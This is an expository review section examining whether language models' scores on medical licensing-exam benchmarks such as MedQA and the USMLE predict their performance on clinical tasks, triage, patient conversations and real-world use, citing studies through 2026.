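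## Whether examination scores predict clinical work

Nobody has done an equivalent of the Pennsylvania study for language models. Researchers can still test the more modest claim that models with higher examination scores also do better at clinical tasks. Many models have answered the MedQA questions, and other researchers have tried the same models on diagnoses, patients' questions and hospital notes.

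### A correlation from 168 studies

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, gathered 702 clinical results for 85 language models from 168 studies from January 2023 to January 2025. For each clinical task, they compared how the models ranked with how they ranked on each of 15 benchmarks. MedQA matched the clinical rankings most closely, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.59. The medical benchmarks agreed better with each other, at 0.79 on average.

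Kim and Yoon also calculated Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between the MedQA and clinical task rankings was 0.52. Leaving ties aside, the model that scored higher on MedQA also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs, compared with an expected 50% if the scores were unrelated.

Kim and Yoon describe the clinical results as "real-world", which is generous. About 78% came from written vignettes, quizzes and board examinations, and 66% came from multiple-choice tests. Part of the correlation therefore compares one examination with another, and it weakens as the tests look less like examinations:

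| Source of the clinical test | Tasks | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Board examinations | 19 | 0.76 |
| Quizzes | 20 | 0.66 |
| Frequently asked questions | 8 | 0.58 |
| Clinical vignettes | 34 | 0.54 |
| Other | 13 | 0.36 |

The correlation also varied by task, from 0.70 for diagnosis to 0.52 for answering patients, 0.48 for overall management and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text.

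The 0.59 correlation is based on little data and could be too low or too high. The average task had only 3.6 models, and with three models Spearman's correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Random error in such short rankings usually pulls the average towards zero, so the real link may be somewhat stronger. But the models ranged from weak early ones to GPT-4, which makes a high correlation easier to get, as in Zheng and colleagues' comparison of multiple-choice and open questions. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores from the available scores. Their combined clinical ranking put the small Llama 3.1 8B (2024) above the human pass mark and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) below it, which few people who have used both would believe. Kim and Yoon warn that the Llama estimate is uncertain.

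Tests in other subjects predicted the clinical results nearly as well as MedQA did. The correlation was 0.54 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 0.52 for HumanEval, a programming test. MedQA's predictive power therefore seems to come mostly from general ability, which makes a model better at both arithmetic and diagnosis, rather than from medical knowledge.

The study supports a limited use of examination scores. In 2024 a hospital choosing between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have been right to prefer GPT-4, which had a much higher MedQA score. The scores can't help a hospital choose between two 2026 models that differ by a few questions, and Kim and Yoon's data included no reasoning models. The correlation also doesn't measure how good the models' clinical advice is, so it could be just as high if every model gave dangerous advice.

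NOHARM (2025) tests for harm directly, using 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor consulted a specialist. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. According to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, advice from the 31 models tested had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Safety correlated only moderately with scores on existing tests of medical knowledge.

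### Asking the patient

An examination candidate receives facts that somebody else has collected. CRAFT-MD, which Shreya Johri and others published in 2025, tests models that have to collect the facts themselves. One language model plays a patient and answers from an examination vignette, while the model under test asks questions and then makes a diagnosis. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, all released by the end of 2023, diagnosed less accurately after a conversation than after reading the vignette. The disease was the same in both versions, so the drop in accuracy came from the conversation, though poor answers from the simulated patient could account for some of it.

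Later systems did much better. In a 2025 study by Tao Tu and others at Google, actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either a primary care doctor or a version of PaLM 2 (2023) that Google trained for medical conversation. The study was double-blind. The model's first choice of diagnosis was right in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the doctors. A 2026 study added skin photographs and heart tracings, and Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) listed the right diagnosis among its first three in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for doctors. Another 2026 study followed patients over several visits. A specially trained Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) produced an appropriate plan at the first visit in 95% of scenarios, compared with 72% for doctors.

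All three studies had the doctors type in a chat window, which is not how they normally work. They could not examine anyone or hear them speak, so the comparison probably favors the models. It still shows that language models can take a history.

Examination scores would not have predicted which models could diagnose patients through conversation. GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2, a medical version of PaLM 2, had almost the same MedQA score in 2023. GPT-4 lost accuracy in CRAFT-MD, while Google's conversational version of PaLM 2 later beat doctors in a separate test. The two tests used different cases and patients, so their results can't be used to rank the models, but they suggest that training for conversation matters separately from medical knowledge.

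### Working from records

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi et al., 2026) cites a review in which only 5% of model evaluations used data from real patient records, while 64% concentrated on licensing examinations and diagnosis. Real records contain contradictions, gaps and private shorthand that a question writer would clean up.

MedHELM is an attempt to cover the rest of the work. Its makers drew up a list of 121 tasks, had 29 clinicians check it, and assembled 37 tests, including 12 new ones built from patient records. They kept 14 of the datasets private, partly to stop them from ending up in training text. They then tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025:

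| Kind of work | Range of scores, nine models |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
| Help with medical research | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration | 0.53–0.63 |

The models did worst at tasks involving numbers and codes, such as calculating a medical value from a note, writing a database query, or assigning billing codes. Licensing examinations test almost none of these skills. But scores for different kinds of work are not directly comparable, because the answers were marked in different ways. A jury of three language models marked the free-text answers. Its agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other, which was 0.43. Scores for notes are therefore fairly uncertain.

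MedHELM includes MedQA and HEAD-QA among its 37 tests, so examination results can be roughly compared with the rest. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini (both January 2025) were among the leaders on the examination questions and came top overall, each winning 66% of its comparisons with other models. GPT-4o (May 2024) was also among the leaders on those questions but came fifth overall, with 58%. Examination scores broadly matched overall performance but did not show differences that would matter to a buyer. Ren and colleagues report a "pronounced gap" between examination performance and decision-making on MR-Bench, a test they built from hospital data.

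### Guideline knowledge and its use

Med Evidence Bench, which appeared in November 2026, is the most recent of these tests and the only one designed to separate knowing a rule from using it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its 1,536 items, which are in Chinese and divided into three levels. The first level has 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines. The second has 852 standard scenarios that state the clinical question and supply the facts needed to answer it. The third has 365 real laboratory reports with little background and no stated problem, so the model has to work out what is wrong.

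One of the laboratory items concerns a patient with fatty liver disease who may have scarring of the liver. The model has to notice that the patient's age and three blood results can be combined into an index,

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT),

where AST and ALT are liver enzymes. An invented 60-year-old with an AST of 50, an ALT of 36 and a platelet count of 150 would have an index of 3000/900, or 3.3. A common threshold for suspecting advanced scarring is 2.67. The model then has to find the guideline that applies and suggest a next step.

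For each open item, doctors listed what a good answer should contain, with points for each element. The score is the share of points a system earns, and an item with a safety-critical error earns nothing. The ten systems, all current in 2026, answered between 311 and 318 of the 319 guideline questions correctly but did far worse on the other two levels. The table shows six of the systems.

| System | Standard scenarios | Laboratory reports |
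|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 (June 2026), medical | 0.658 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (September 2026 version) | 0.448 | 0.213 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 0.442 | 0.345 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 0.374 | 0.313 |
| OpenEvidence (May 2026), medical | 0.363 | 0.447 |
| Spark X2 (February 2026) | 0.292 | 0.182 |

On the laboratory reports, the models earned 77% of the points for picking out the relevant findings, but 39% for calculations, 37% for applying a rule to the patient, 17% for citing the right evidence and 16% for recommendations.

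The last two figures make the models look worse than they are. To get the points for evidence, a model had to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt only asked for an interpretation. Zhao, Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. The recommendations score has the same problem to a lesser degree, since a model asked only to interpret a report might reasonably not recommend anything. Longer answers also scored higher, by about 0.06 per thousand characters. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows whether a good doctor would score 0.45 or 0.9.

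Even so, the ten models recalled guidelines almost perfectly but were much worse at applying them, so recall does not guarantee use. This does not show that recall is irrelevant, because none of the models lacked it. The models' scores on the guideline questions were too close together for their ranking to predict anything, as is now the case with MedQA.

### Models against doctors

The best evidence for the other side comes from experiments in which models and doctors did the same clinical task. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight such experiments from 2024 to 2026. Three are the consultations with actors, and the other five are in the table.

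| Task and year of study | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six written cases (2024) | GPT-4 (2023) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, five written cases (2025) | GPT-4 (2023) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis among first ten guesses, 302 published cases (2025) | Adapted PaLM 2 (2023) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Second opinion, 76 emergency patients (2026) | o1 (2024) | 55.3% | not tested | 67.1% |
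| Diagnosis, 311 emergency cases from records (2026) | GPT-4o and o1-preview (2024) | 78.1% | not tested | 87.8% |

The first three used cases written up to contain enough clues, so they share much of an examination's artificiality. The last two are harder to dismiss. In the study of 76 emergency patients, o1 named the right or nearly the right diagnosis in 51 cases and the doctors in 42, but that difference is not large, and the model saw only text. In the other study, the models worked inside a simulated record system and had to request information. They requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, while the doctors requested 38.3%. However, the researchers generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries, which are written by people who already know the diagnosis.

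Examination scores and case scores rose together from one generation of models to the next. On management cases, GPT-4 scored 44% in the earlier trial and OpenAI's o1 scored 89% in the 2026 study. The two sets of cases were probably about equally hard, since doctors scored 36% on the first and 34% on the second. On MedQA, GPT-4 scored 86% and o1-preview scored 96%. A model can thus improve a good deal at clinical reasoning while its examination score, already near the top, rises by ten points.

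None of these experiments compared enough models to test whether examination scores explained the results. In the first trial, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, barely better than doctors without it, even though GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

### In the clinic

Two reports from Kenya suggest that live care raises the same problem. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool on GPT-4o (2024) that checked clinicians' decisions as they filled in the electronic record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to clinicians with or without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Staff who phoned patients afterwards found no significant difference in how the two groups were doing.

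Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a useful tool might not change whether they recover. But the reviewers judged the written record, so some of the improvement may have come from better notes. Several of the researchers also work for Penda.

Kucharski describes a smaller analysis of almost 1,500 encounters in Kenyan primary care. The tool's advice matched local guidelines 99% of the time, and in about 8% of encounters it corrected a potentially risky decision. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions to edit their notes. When they acted on advice, they were more likely to take the harmful suggestions than the beneficial ones, so a tool that is nearly always right can still do harm.

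There is still little evidence about how these systems affect patients' health. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, quotes MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who considers it insufficient to claim that any of them will improve outcomes.

### In the hands of the public

Examination scores failed most clearly as a predictor in a randomised study of people without medical training. Andrew Bean and others, mostly at Oxford, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, and the rest used whatever source they liked.

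When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Healthcare Brew (2026) apparently refers to this study when it reports that chatbots triaged users wrongly most of the time, although the participants made the final choice.

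Much of the loss occurred in the conversation, where participants left out important symptoms and did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions. The participants were imagining the illness, and someone with real chest pain might type more carefully. Newer models may also ask more questions. But neither the models' results on medical questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted how badly people would do when using the models. This study is more relevant than any MedQA score to a hospital or health service considering offering a chatbot to the public.

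### The same emergencies in four formats

In February 2026, news outlets reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, had missed half of all emergencies. The figure comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), a study of triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The team wrote 60 vignettes, made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race and sex, and collected 960 answers. In 52% of emergencies, the service recommended something less urgent than going to an emergency department immediately. One of the journal's reviewers called the design rigorous.

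The prompt resembled an examination. The model had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) through C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) to D (go to the emergency department now). It had to rely only on the message and could not ask questions. According to Pulse, OpenAI objected that people do not use the service this way.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) broke down the 52% figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as the single correct answer: two described a severe asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The 52% comes from 33 wrong answers out of 64, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma.

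They then ran all 60 vignettes, in one version each, through six models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer:

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Four emergencies rated below D |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, choose a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
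| Patient's own style, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style, choose a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the failure rate for emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. Two language models judged each free answer by converting it into a letter, and every free answer they rated too low was given a C. For the diabetic patient without test results, the free answers typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones now, being seen today, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or could not be checked. The scale has no letter for "today", and the judges were told to ignore the conditional advice. About 60% of all free answers contained such a condition.

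Neither free answers nor letter choices were better in both experiments. In the earlier experiment, which used an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. In the later experiment, having to pick a letter mostly removed the failure. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had at first argued that natural conversation corrects the models' failures, but withdrew that general claim when the larger experiment contradicted it.

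Their reply does not clear ChatGPT Health either, which they could not test because OpenAI does not offer it in their region. Their main experiment also left out the other versions of each vignette, which can change the result. When they ran all 16 versions of each of two emergencies with the original prompt, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 asthma cases and 9 of 16 diabetic ones. Claude was particularly unreliable when the message contained a remark that made the condition seem less serious. Both models received the same format, so the difference comes from the models.

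The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the service fails real users, but the worry behind it was reasonable. A fairer test would let the model ask questions and receive answers prepared in advance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose such a test but have not yet run it.

### General models or clinical tools?

Doctors who use AI can choose between a general model, such as GPT or Claude, and a tool built for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence. In 2026 researchers reached opposite conclusions about which is better. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026. According to Spichak, the revised version compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2 (December 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 (both early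 2026). The general models did better on MedQA, on HealthBench (OpenAI's set of health conversations) and on 100 questions from practising doctors.

A reviewer had complained of "fundamental flaws" in the first submission, which relied only on MedQA and HealthBench, with AI models as judges. In response, the team added the doctors' questions, and 12 physicians marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. OpenEvidence still demanded a retraction, arguing that the general models had seen the test questions in training and that HealthBench rewarded style. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, which the team's senior researcher, Eric Oermann, denies. The company had advertised its own perfect score on the USMLE, which weakens its complaint about MedQA.

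Two weeks later, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported how 149 doctors judged answers to 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. The doctors compared two answers at a time, on topics from their own specialty. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21.1 points. All of these systems were current in June 2026.

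OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors, though the researchers do not work for the company and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. The typical comparison took about two minutes, long enough to rate two answers on five scales but not to check either against the literature. The lead persisted but was smaller among doctors who had no OpenEvidence account.

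Feng and colleagues report that the 100 questions in the first study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, so each side won on questions from its own users. This cannot fully explain the different results, because the two studies also disagreed on questions from HealthBench. On those, AI judges preferred the general models, whereas Feng's doctors preferred OpenEvidence, by 14.1 points for accuracy. The graders seem to matter as much as the questions. When Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to judge the pairs the doctors had judged, it favoured its own answers, and its ranking of the four systems was slightly closer to the reverse of the doctors' ranking than to the ranking itself.

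Other tests disagree on whether medical or general models perform better. *LiveMedBench* (February 2026) compared 38 models and found that general models consistently beat medical ones, with GPT-5.2 leading at 39.2%. In Med Evidence Bench, the two medical systems came first and second overall, but rankings varied by task: OpenEvidence was first on laboratory reports and only seventh on standard scenarios. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at an academic centre in Boston, told Spichak that he uses both kinds of model, looking up drug doses in OpenEvidence and taking difficult cases to a general model.

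## Who gains from a system that answers examination questions

In their 2021 survey, Jin and colleagues named no specific user for examination questions. Students, teachers, examiners, researchers and companies have since found uses for systems that answer them, though the evidence of benefit is much stronger for some groups than for others.

### Students and teachers

Students who get a practice question wrong want to know why, but many practice questions come without an explanation. Ch’en, Day and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 generated answer rationales to multiple choice assessment questions*, surveyed eight course directors at an American medical school. Three had no explanations for any of their questions. Of the four who estimated how long it takes to write an explanation, two said half an hour or more. Earlier research suggests that the effort is worthwhile, because students who received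 explanations of both right and wrong options improved more on a re-test than students who were given only the correct answer.

The team gave GPT-4 ten questions from each course, and it answered 75 of the 80 correctly on the first attempt. For the other five, the team gave it the right answer and asked again. The directors, each judging their own questions, would have used 53 of the explanations unchanged and 25 after editing, and they rejected two. Most needed four minutes or less to review an explanation. They gave lower marks to the explanations for questions GPT-4 had first got wrong, even though it had the right answer when it wrote the final versions.

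Accuracy on examination questions matters directly to students, who want answers to those very questions. Wrong answers can be hard to spot. In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT's explanations agreed with its answers 99% of the time when the answer was right and 85% when it was wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are probably no easier for students to notice.

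Ch'en and colleagues did not test whether students learned anything from the explanations. *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students* (Kalam, Masoud and colleagues, 2025) reports a small randomised trial that tested learning. In it, 33 first-year students took a ten-question quiz, with each group allowed one kind of help, and retook it a week later with no help.

| Help during the first quiz | Students | First quiz | A week later, without help |
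|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| Web searches, without AI tools | 12 | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| Lectures and course textbooks | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |

The first column of scores mostly measures how quickly a student can look up an answer. The second is a better measure of learning, but its differences could easily be due to chance. Kalam and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 72 students to detect a difference of that size reliably. *Comparing AI-Assisted Problem-Solving Ability With Internet Search Engine and e-Books* reports that students who had not studied pharmacology but used ChatGPT-4o outscored students who had studied it and used ordinary resources. The paper rightly does not call this learning, because a student who copied the answer would get the same score. Neither study tested the more promising use, in which students answer first and read the explanation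 afterwards.

### Examination boards

Examiners could use a model to write items, estimate their difficulty, or find faulty ones before candidates see them. Researchers have studied item writing the most. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies. On a ten-point scale, experts rated GPT-4's questions within 0.13 points of human-written ones for relevance, clarity and the quality of the distractors. But only five of the 15 studies included human-written questions, and Riehm and colleagues rate the certainty of these comparisons as very low. A separate study, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Multiple-Choice Questions for Ophthalmology Education*, found that GPT-4's questions got median ratings comparable to those of questions that several experts had reviewed and revised.

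A question can impress an expert and still test candidates poorly, because its discrimination, or how well it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones, only becomes known when candidates answer it. *Artificial intelligence and immersive digital technologies in periodontal education*, a review of dental education, describes a randomised trial in which an AI-written examination covered more of the subject than a human-written one but had significantly lower discrimination. Low discrimination is a serious fault for a board that has to rank candidates. Students also found the AI-written examination's difficulty less appropriate.

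A model's successes and failures are a poor guide to how hard questions are for candidates. An older version of ChatGPT correctly answered 57.7% of 3,000 practice questions for Step 2 of the USMLE, according to *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT’s Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions*. It did worse on harder questions, but the correlation was only −0.29. The twelve set-ups on Spain's 2026 papers matched candidates' results only a little more closely. An examiner could instead ask a model to predict how many candidates will answer a question correctly, but these results do not measure how well it would do that.

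A difference between a model's answer and the answer key is a slightly better warning of a faulty question. By a rough estimate from Google's figures, physicians found fault with about 14% of the MedQA questions on which Med-Gemini's answer differed from the key, twice the rate in the whole test. But an examiner who reviewed only those questions would have missed most of the faulty ones, because the model usually gave the official answer to them. A model that had not been trained on questions from the same banks might do better.

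### Researchers

Researchers benefit most clearly, because they need to compare many models without paying doctors to read the answers. Qiao Jin, who led the 2021 survey, later defended this use on a personal blog, partly answering the survey's doubt about real utility. Jin also called multiple choice unrealistic, since patients do not arrive with a list of possible answers. In Jin's view, a model that cannot reach 60% on MedQA should never go on to clinical testing, and the field may need harder question sets for quick, cheap screening.

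Multiple-choice tests often rank models much as more expensive open-question tests do. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tests models on questions about patients' discharge summaries in both formats. Across 23 models, the two sets of clinical content scores had a correlation of 0.95, or 0.88 when calculated from the rankings. All 23 scored lower on the open questions. Researchers can therefore often use multiple-choice scores to compare models, but these scores overstate how well the models would do without answer options.

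HEAD-QA is still in use seven years after its publication. Researchers have used it to evaluate the RWKV, Falcon and OLMo families of open models, according to Correa-Guillén and colleagues. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) used it in *TELLME* to test a training method based on the finding from education that quizzes help people remember what they study. They trained small models on 100,000 medical abstracts, each followed by three questions and answers on related knowledge. HEAD-QA scores rose by 0.3 to 1.2 points in the four models they tried, but the average gain over three medical benchmarks was a negligible 0.09 points.

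This disappointing result shows what such a benchmark is for. The method worked much better in finance, and without a medical test its inventors might have assumed it worked in medicine too. The scores also had plenty of room to rise, since the best of the four models reached only 43.0%. In another team's tests, which used a different version of the questions (HEAD-QA v2) and a different procedure, Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size and family, scored 70.4%. The benchmark is useful for comparing models within one experiment, but much less useful for comparing results from different experiments.

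Examination questions also give researchers a starting point in languages with little other medical test material. *HealMed* (2026) covers nine languages, including Swahili and Zulu. On one of its tests, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 94.7% in English and 92.0% in Zulu. Correa-Guillén and colleagues checked the machine-translated versions of HEAD-QA v2 by translating the questions back into Spanish and comparing them with the originals. Word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66 for Galician and 0.33 for Russian. This check favours languages close to Spanish, because a translation that left half the Spanish words unchanged could still closely match the original when translated back, so a Galician speaker still has to read the questions before anyone relies on the scores.

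Official examination papers can be used for more than counting right answers. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) uses 2,595 questions from twelve of Spain's medical specialty-entry examinations. It applies the examination's scoring rules and published ranks to find where each of four open models would place among the candidates. Doctors have published comments on the answer options for many of the questions, so the paper can also examine the models' reasoning. It also tests whether the models use the clinical images.

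### A perfect score as advertising

Companies use examination scores to sell their products. OpenEvidence (2023) announced in a press release that its system was the first to score above 90% on the USMLE, and added that single-point differences on the test matter greatly in practice. In August 2025 it announced the first perfect score.

The company tested its system on sample questions that the USMLE had published in June 2022, not on the examination that doctors take. It used the spreadsheets of these questions that Kung and colleagues had prepared for their test of ChatGPT. Kung and colleagues started with 376 questions and removed those with images. They report that 350 remained, but their figures for the three Steps add up to 343. Either total is about a third as many questions as a human candidate answers.

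In the spreadsheets, the company corrected a recording error in one question and rejected the official answer to another, about the antidepressant Wellbutrin. Seven psychiatrists agreed with the system's answer, and the company says that the drug's official label supports it. The company may well be right about Wellbutrin, and the case shows that a model can help examiners find wrong official answers. But a company has a reason to check the official answers its system disagrees with and little reason to check those it matches, so corrections made this way tend to raise the score.

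The sample questions had also been public for three years. Kung and colleagues could argue in 2023 that ChatGPT had never seen them because its training text ended before their release, but nobody could assume that about a system built in 2025. The announcement includes an explanation for every answer, so readers can check the reasoning, but not the number of times the company ran the test.

A system is more likely to get a perfect score at least once if it is run many times. If it has a 99% chance of answering each of 343 questions correctly, and its mistakes are independent, it will get them all right in about 3% of runs, but it has about an 80% chance of at least one perfect score in 50 runs. Deshpande, in *The Real Story Behind OpenEvidence’s “100% on USMLE”*, reports that a rival company, SynthioLabs, got one perfect run after more than fifty attempts. Deshpande runs SynthioLabs, so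 this is weak evidence about OpenEvidence, but it shows how little a single perfect run can mean. Dendritic Health also advertises a score of 100% for its product, on 325 questions.

In an interview for Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*, OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, agreed that a USMLE score is not the best way to evaluate the tool in clinical use. He said the result applied to helping future doctors prepare for the examination. The company offered the explanations free to students. Nadler also said that GPT-5 had scored 97% in the company's own test, a difference of about ten questions.

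Investors and customers may still read the headline differently. When OpenEvidence objected to an unfavourable comparison in 2026, Kucharski quoted an investor's remark that "if you live by the benchmark, you die by the benchmark". OpenEvidence's rank in Med Evidence Bench depended heavily on the kind of scenario, and Zhao and colleagues caution that they used it through its website, not under the same conditions as the other models.

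### What doctors ask at work

Doctors' real questions cover some of the same subjects as examination questions, but an examination question includes much of the information that a working doctor has to find out. The shares below come from John Ely's study, which Jin and colleagues cite.

| Doctor's question | Share | What an examination item supplies |
|---|---|---|
| What is the drug of choice for this condition? | 11% | Four or five drugs, one of them correct |
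| What is the cause of this symptom? | 8% | The relevant history and test results |
| Which test is indicated in this situation? | 8% | A short list of tests |
| What is the dose of this drug? | 7% | The patient's details, if the dose depends on them |

Feng and colleagues sampled more recent questions from the more than one million that American doctors send to OpenEvidence each day. Treatments and their harmful effects were the most common theme, followed by evaluation and management, and then diagnosis and prognosis. This ranking is only a rough guide, because the team sampled equally from 36 specialties and left out follow-up questions.

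One question is which laboratory tests patients need each year after weight-loss surgery. Feng and colleagues print two answers, which both cite the American professional society for this surgery but differ in their advice. One recommends blood tests every three months in the first year and every six months in the second, while the other recommends them every three to six months in the first year and annually after that. One includes zinc and copper in everyone's yearly tests, while the other suggests them mainly after certain operations or when symptoms appear. An examiner could turn this question into an exam item only by choosing one detail and ignoring the rest.

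### What an answer needs besides a letter

Kell, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *What Would it Take to get Biomedical QA Systems into Practice?*, started from a similar problem. Primary care doctors have about one question for every two patients, try to answer only half of them, and usually search for under three minutes. A system asked which antibiotic to use for a urinary infection might reasonably reply "trimethoprim 200mg", but a doctor could not safely act on that alone. The right drug and dose depend on the patient's age and kidneys, on local bacterial resistance, and on whether the patient needs an antibiotic at all. Kell and colleagues proposed six requirements:

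| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Reliable sources | A national guideline should outweigh one expert's editorial |
| Guidance, not a bare fact | British guidance recommends nitrofurantoin for a urinary infection if the kidneys work well enough |
| Fit to the place of work | One hospital's advice on bone scans may not suit a region where scanners are scarce |
| A reason for the answer | A child's dose of an antibiotic should come with the text it was taken from |
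| Honest treatment of conflict | Three reviews disagree on spinal manipulation for headaches |
| Stated uncertainty | A search may find no studies of speech therapy for slurred speech after a brain injury |

None of the nine existing systems and datasets compared with this list met the requirements on place, conflict or uncertainty. Examination questions could hardly do better, because each needs one agreed answer. Spain's health ministry withdraws disputed questions, which is fair to candidates but removes the cases in which a doctor most needs to know that experts disagree.

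The sources and reasons given with answers have improved most since 2021. OpenEvidence's chief executive says it supplies sources with every answer, according to *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), a review for librarians. Feng and colleagues could therefore ask doctors to rate source quality and ease of checking, as well as accuracy, usefulness and completeness. Accuracy alone is not enough, because Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost level on accuracy but differed on clinical usefulness, where Claude's losses exceeded its wins by 13.7 points and Gemini's wins exceeded its losses by 3.5. The doctors agreed poorly about which answers were easy to check, so a citation does not guarantee that they can verify a claim.

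Progress on the other requirements is harder to judge. Feng and colleagues did not separately rate uncertainty, conflicting evidence or local fit, and all their raters practised in the United States. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, told Spichak that OpenEvidence gives better answers than general models, but also said that following its every recommendation would be "crazy" and a huge waste of resources.

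### Regulators and hospitals

Up to 2024, no examination score had helped a language model gain authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* cites an analysis of 1,016 medical devices with AI that the FDA had authorised, none of which used a large language model. This does not show how the FDA would treat such a score if a company submitted one, or what regulators elsewhere would do.

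Hospitals have at least as much reason for caution. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* argues that a health system cannot use a headline accuracy figure to answer any of the questions it would have to ask before deployment. OpenEvidence says clinicians use its tool in more than 10,000 American hospitals and medical centres. But doctors can register individually, so that figure does not mean 10,000 institutions have evaluated the tool or accepted its examination score as a reason to approve it.
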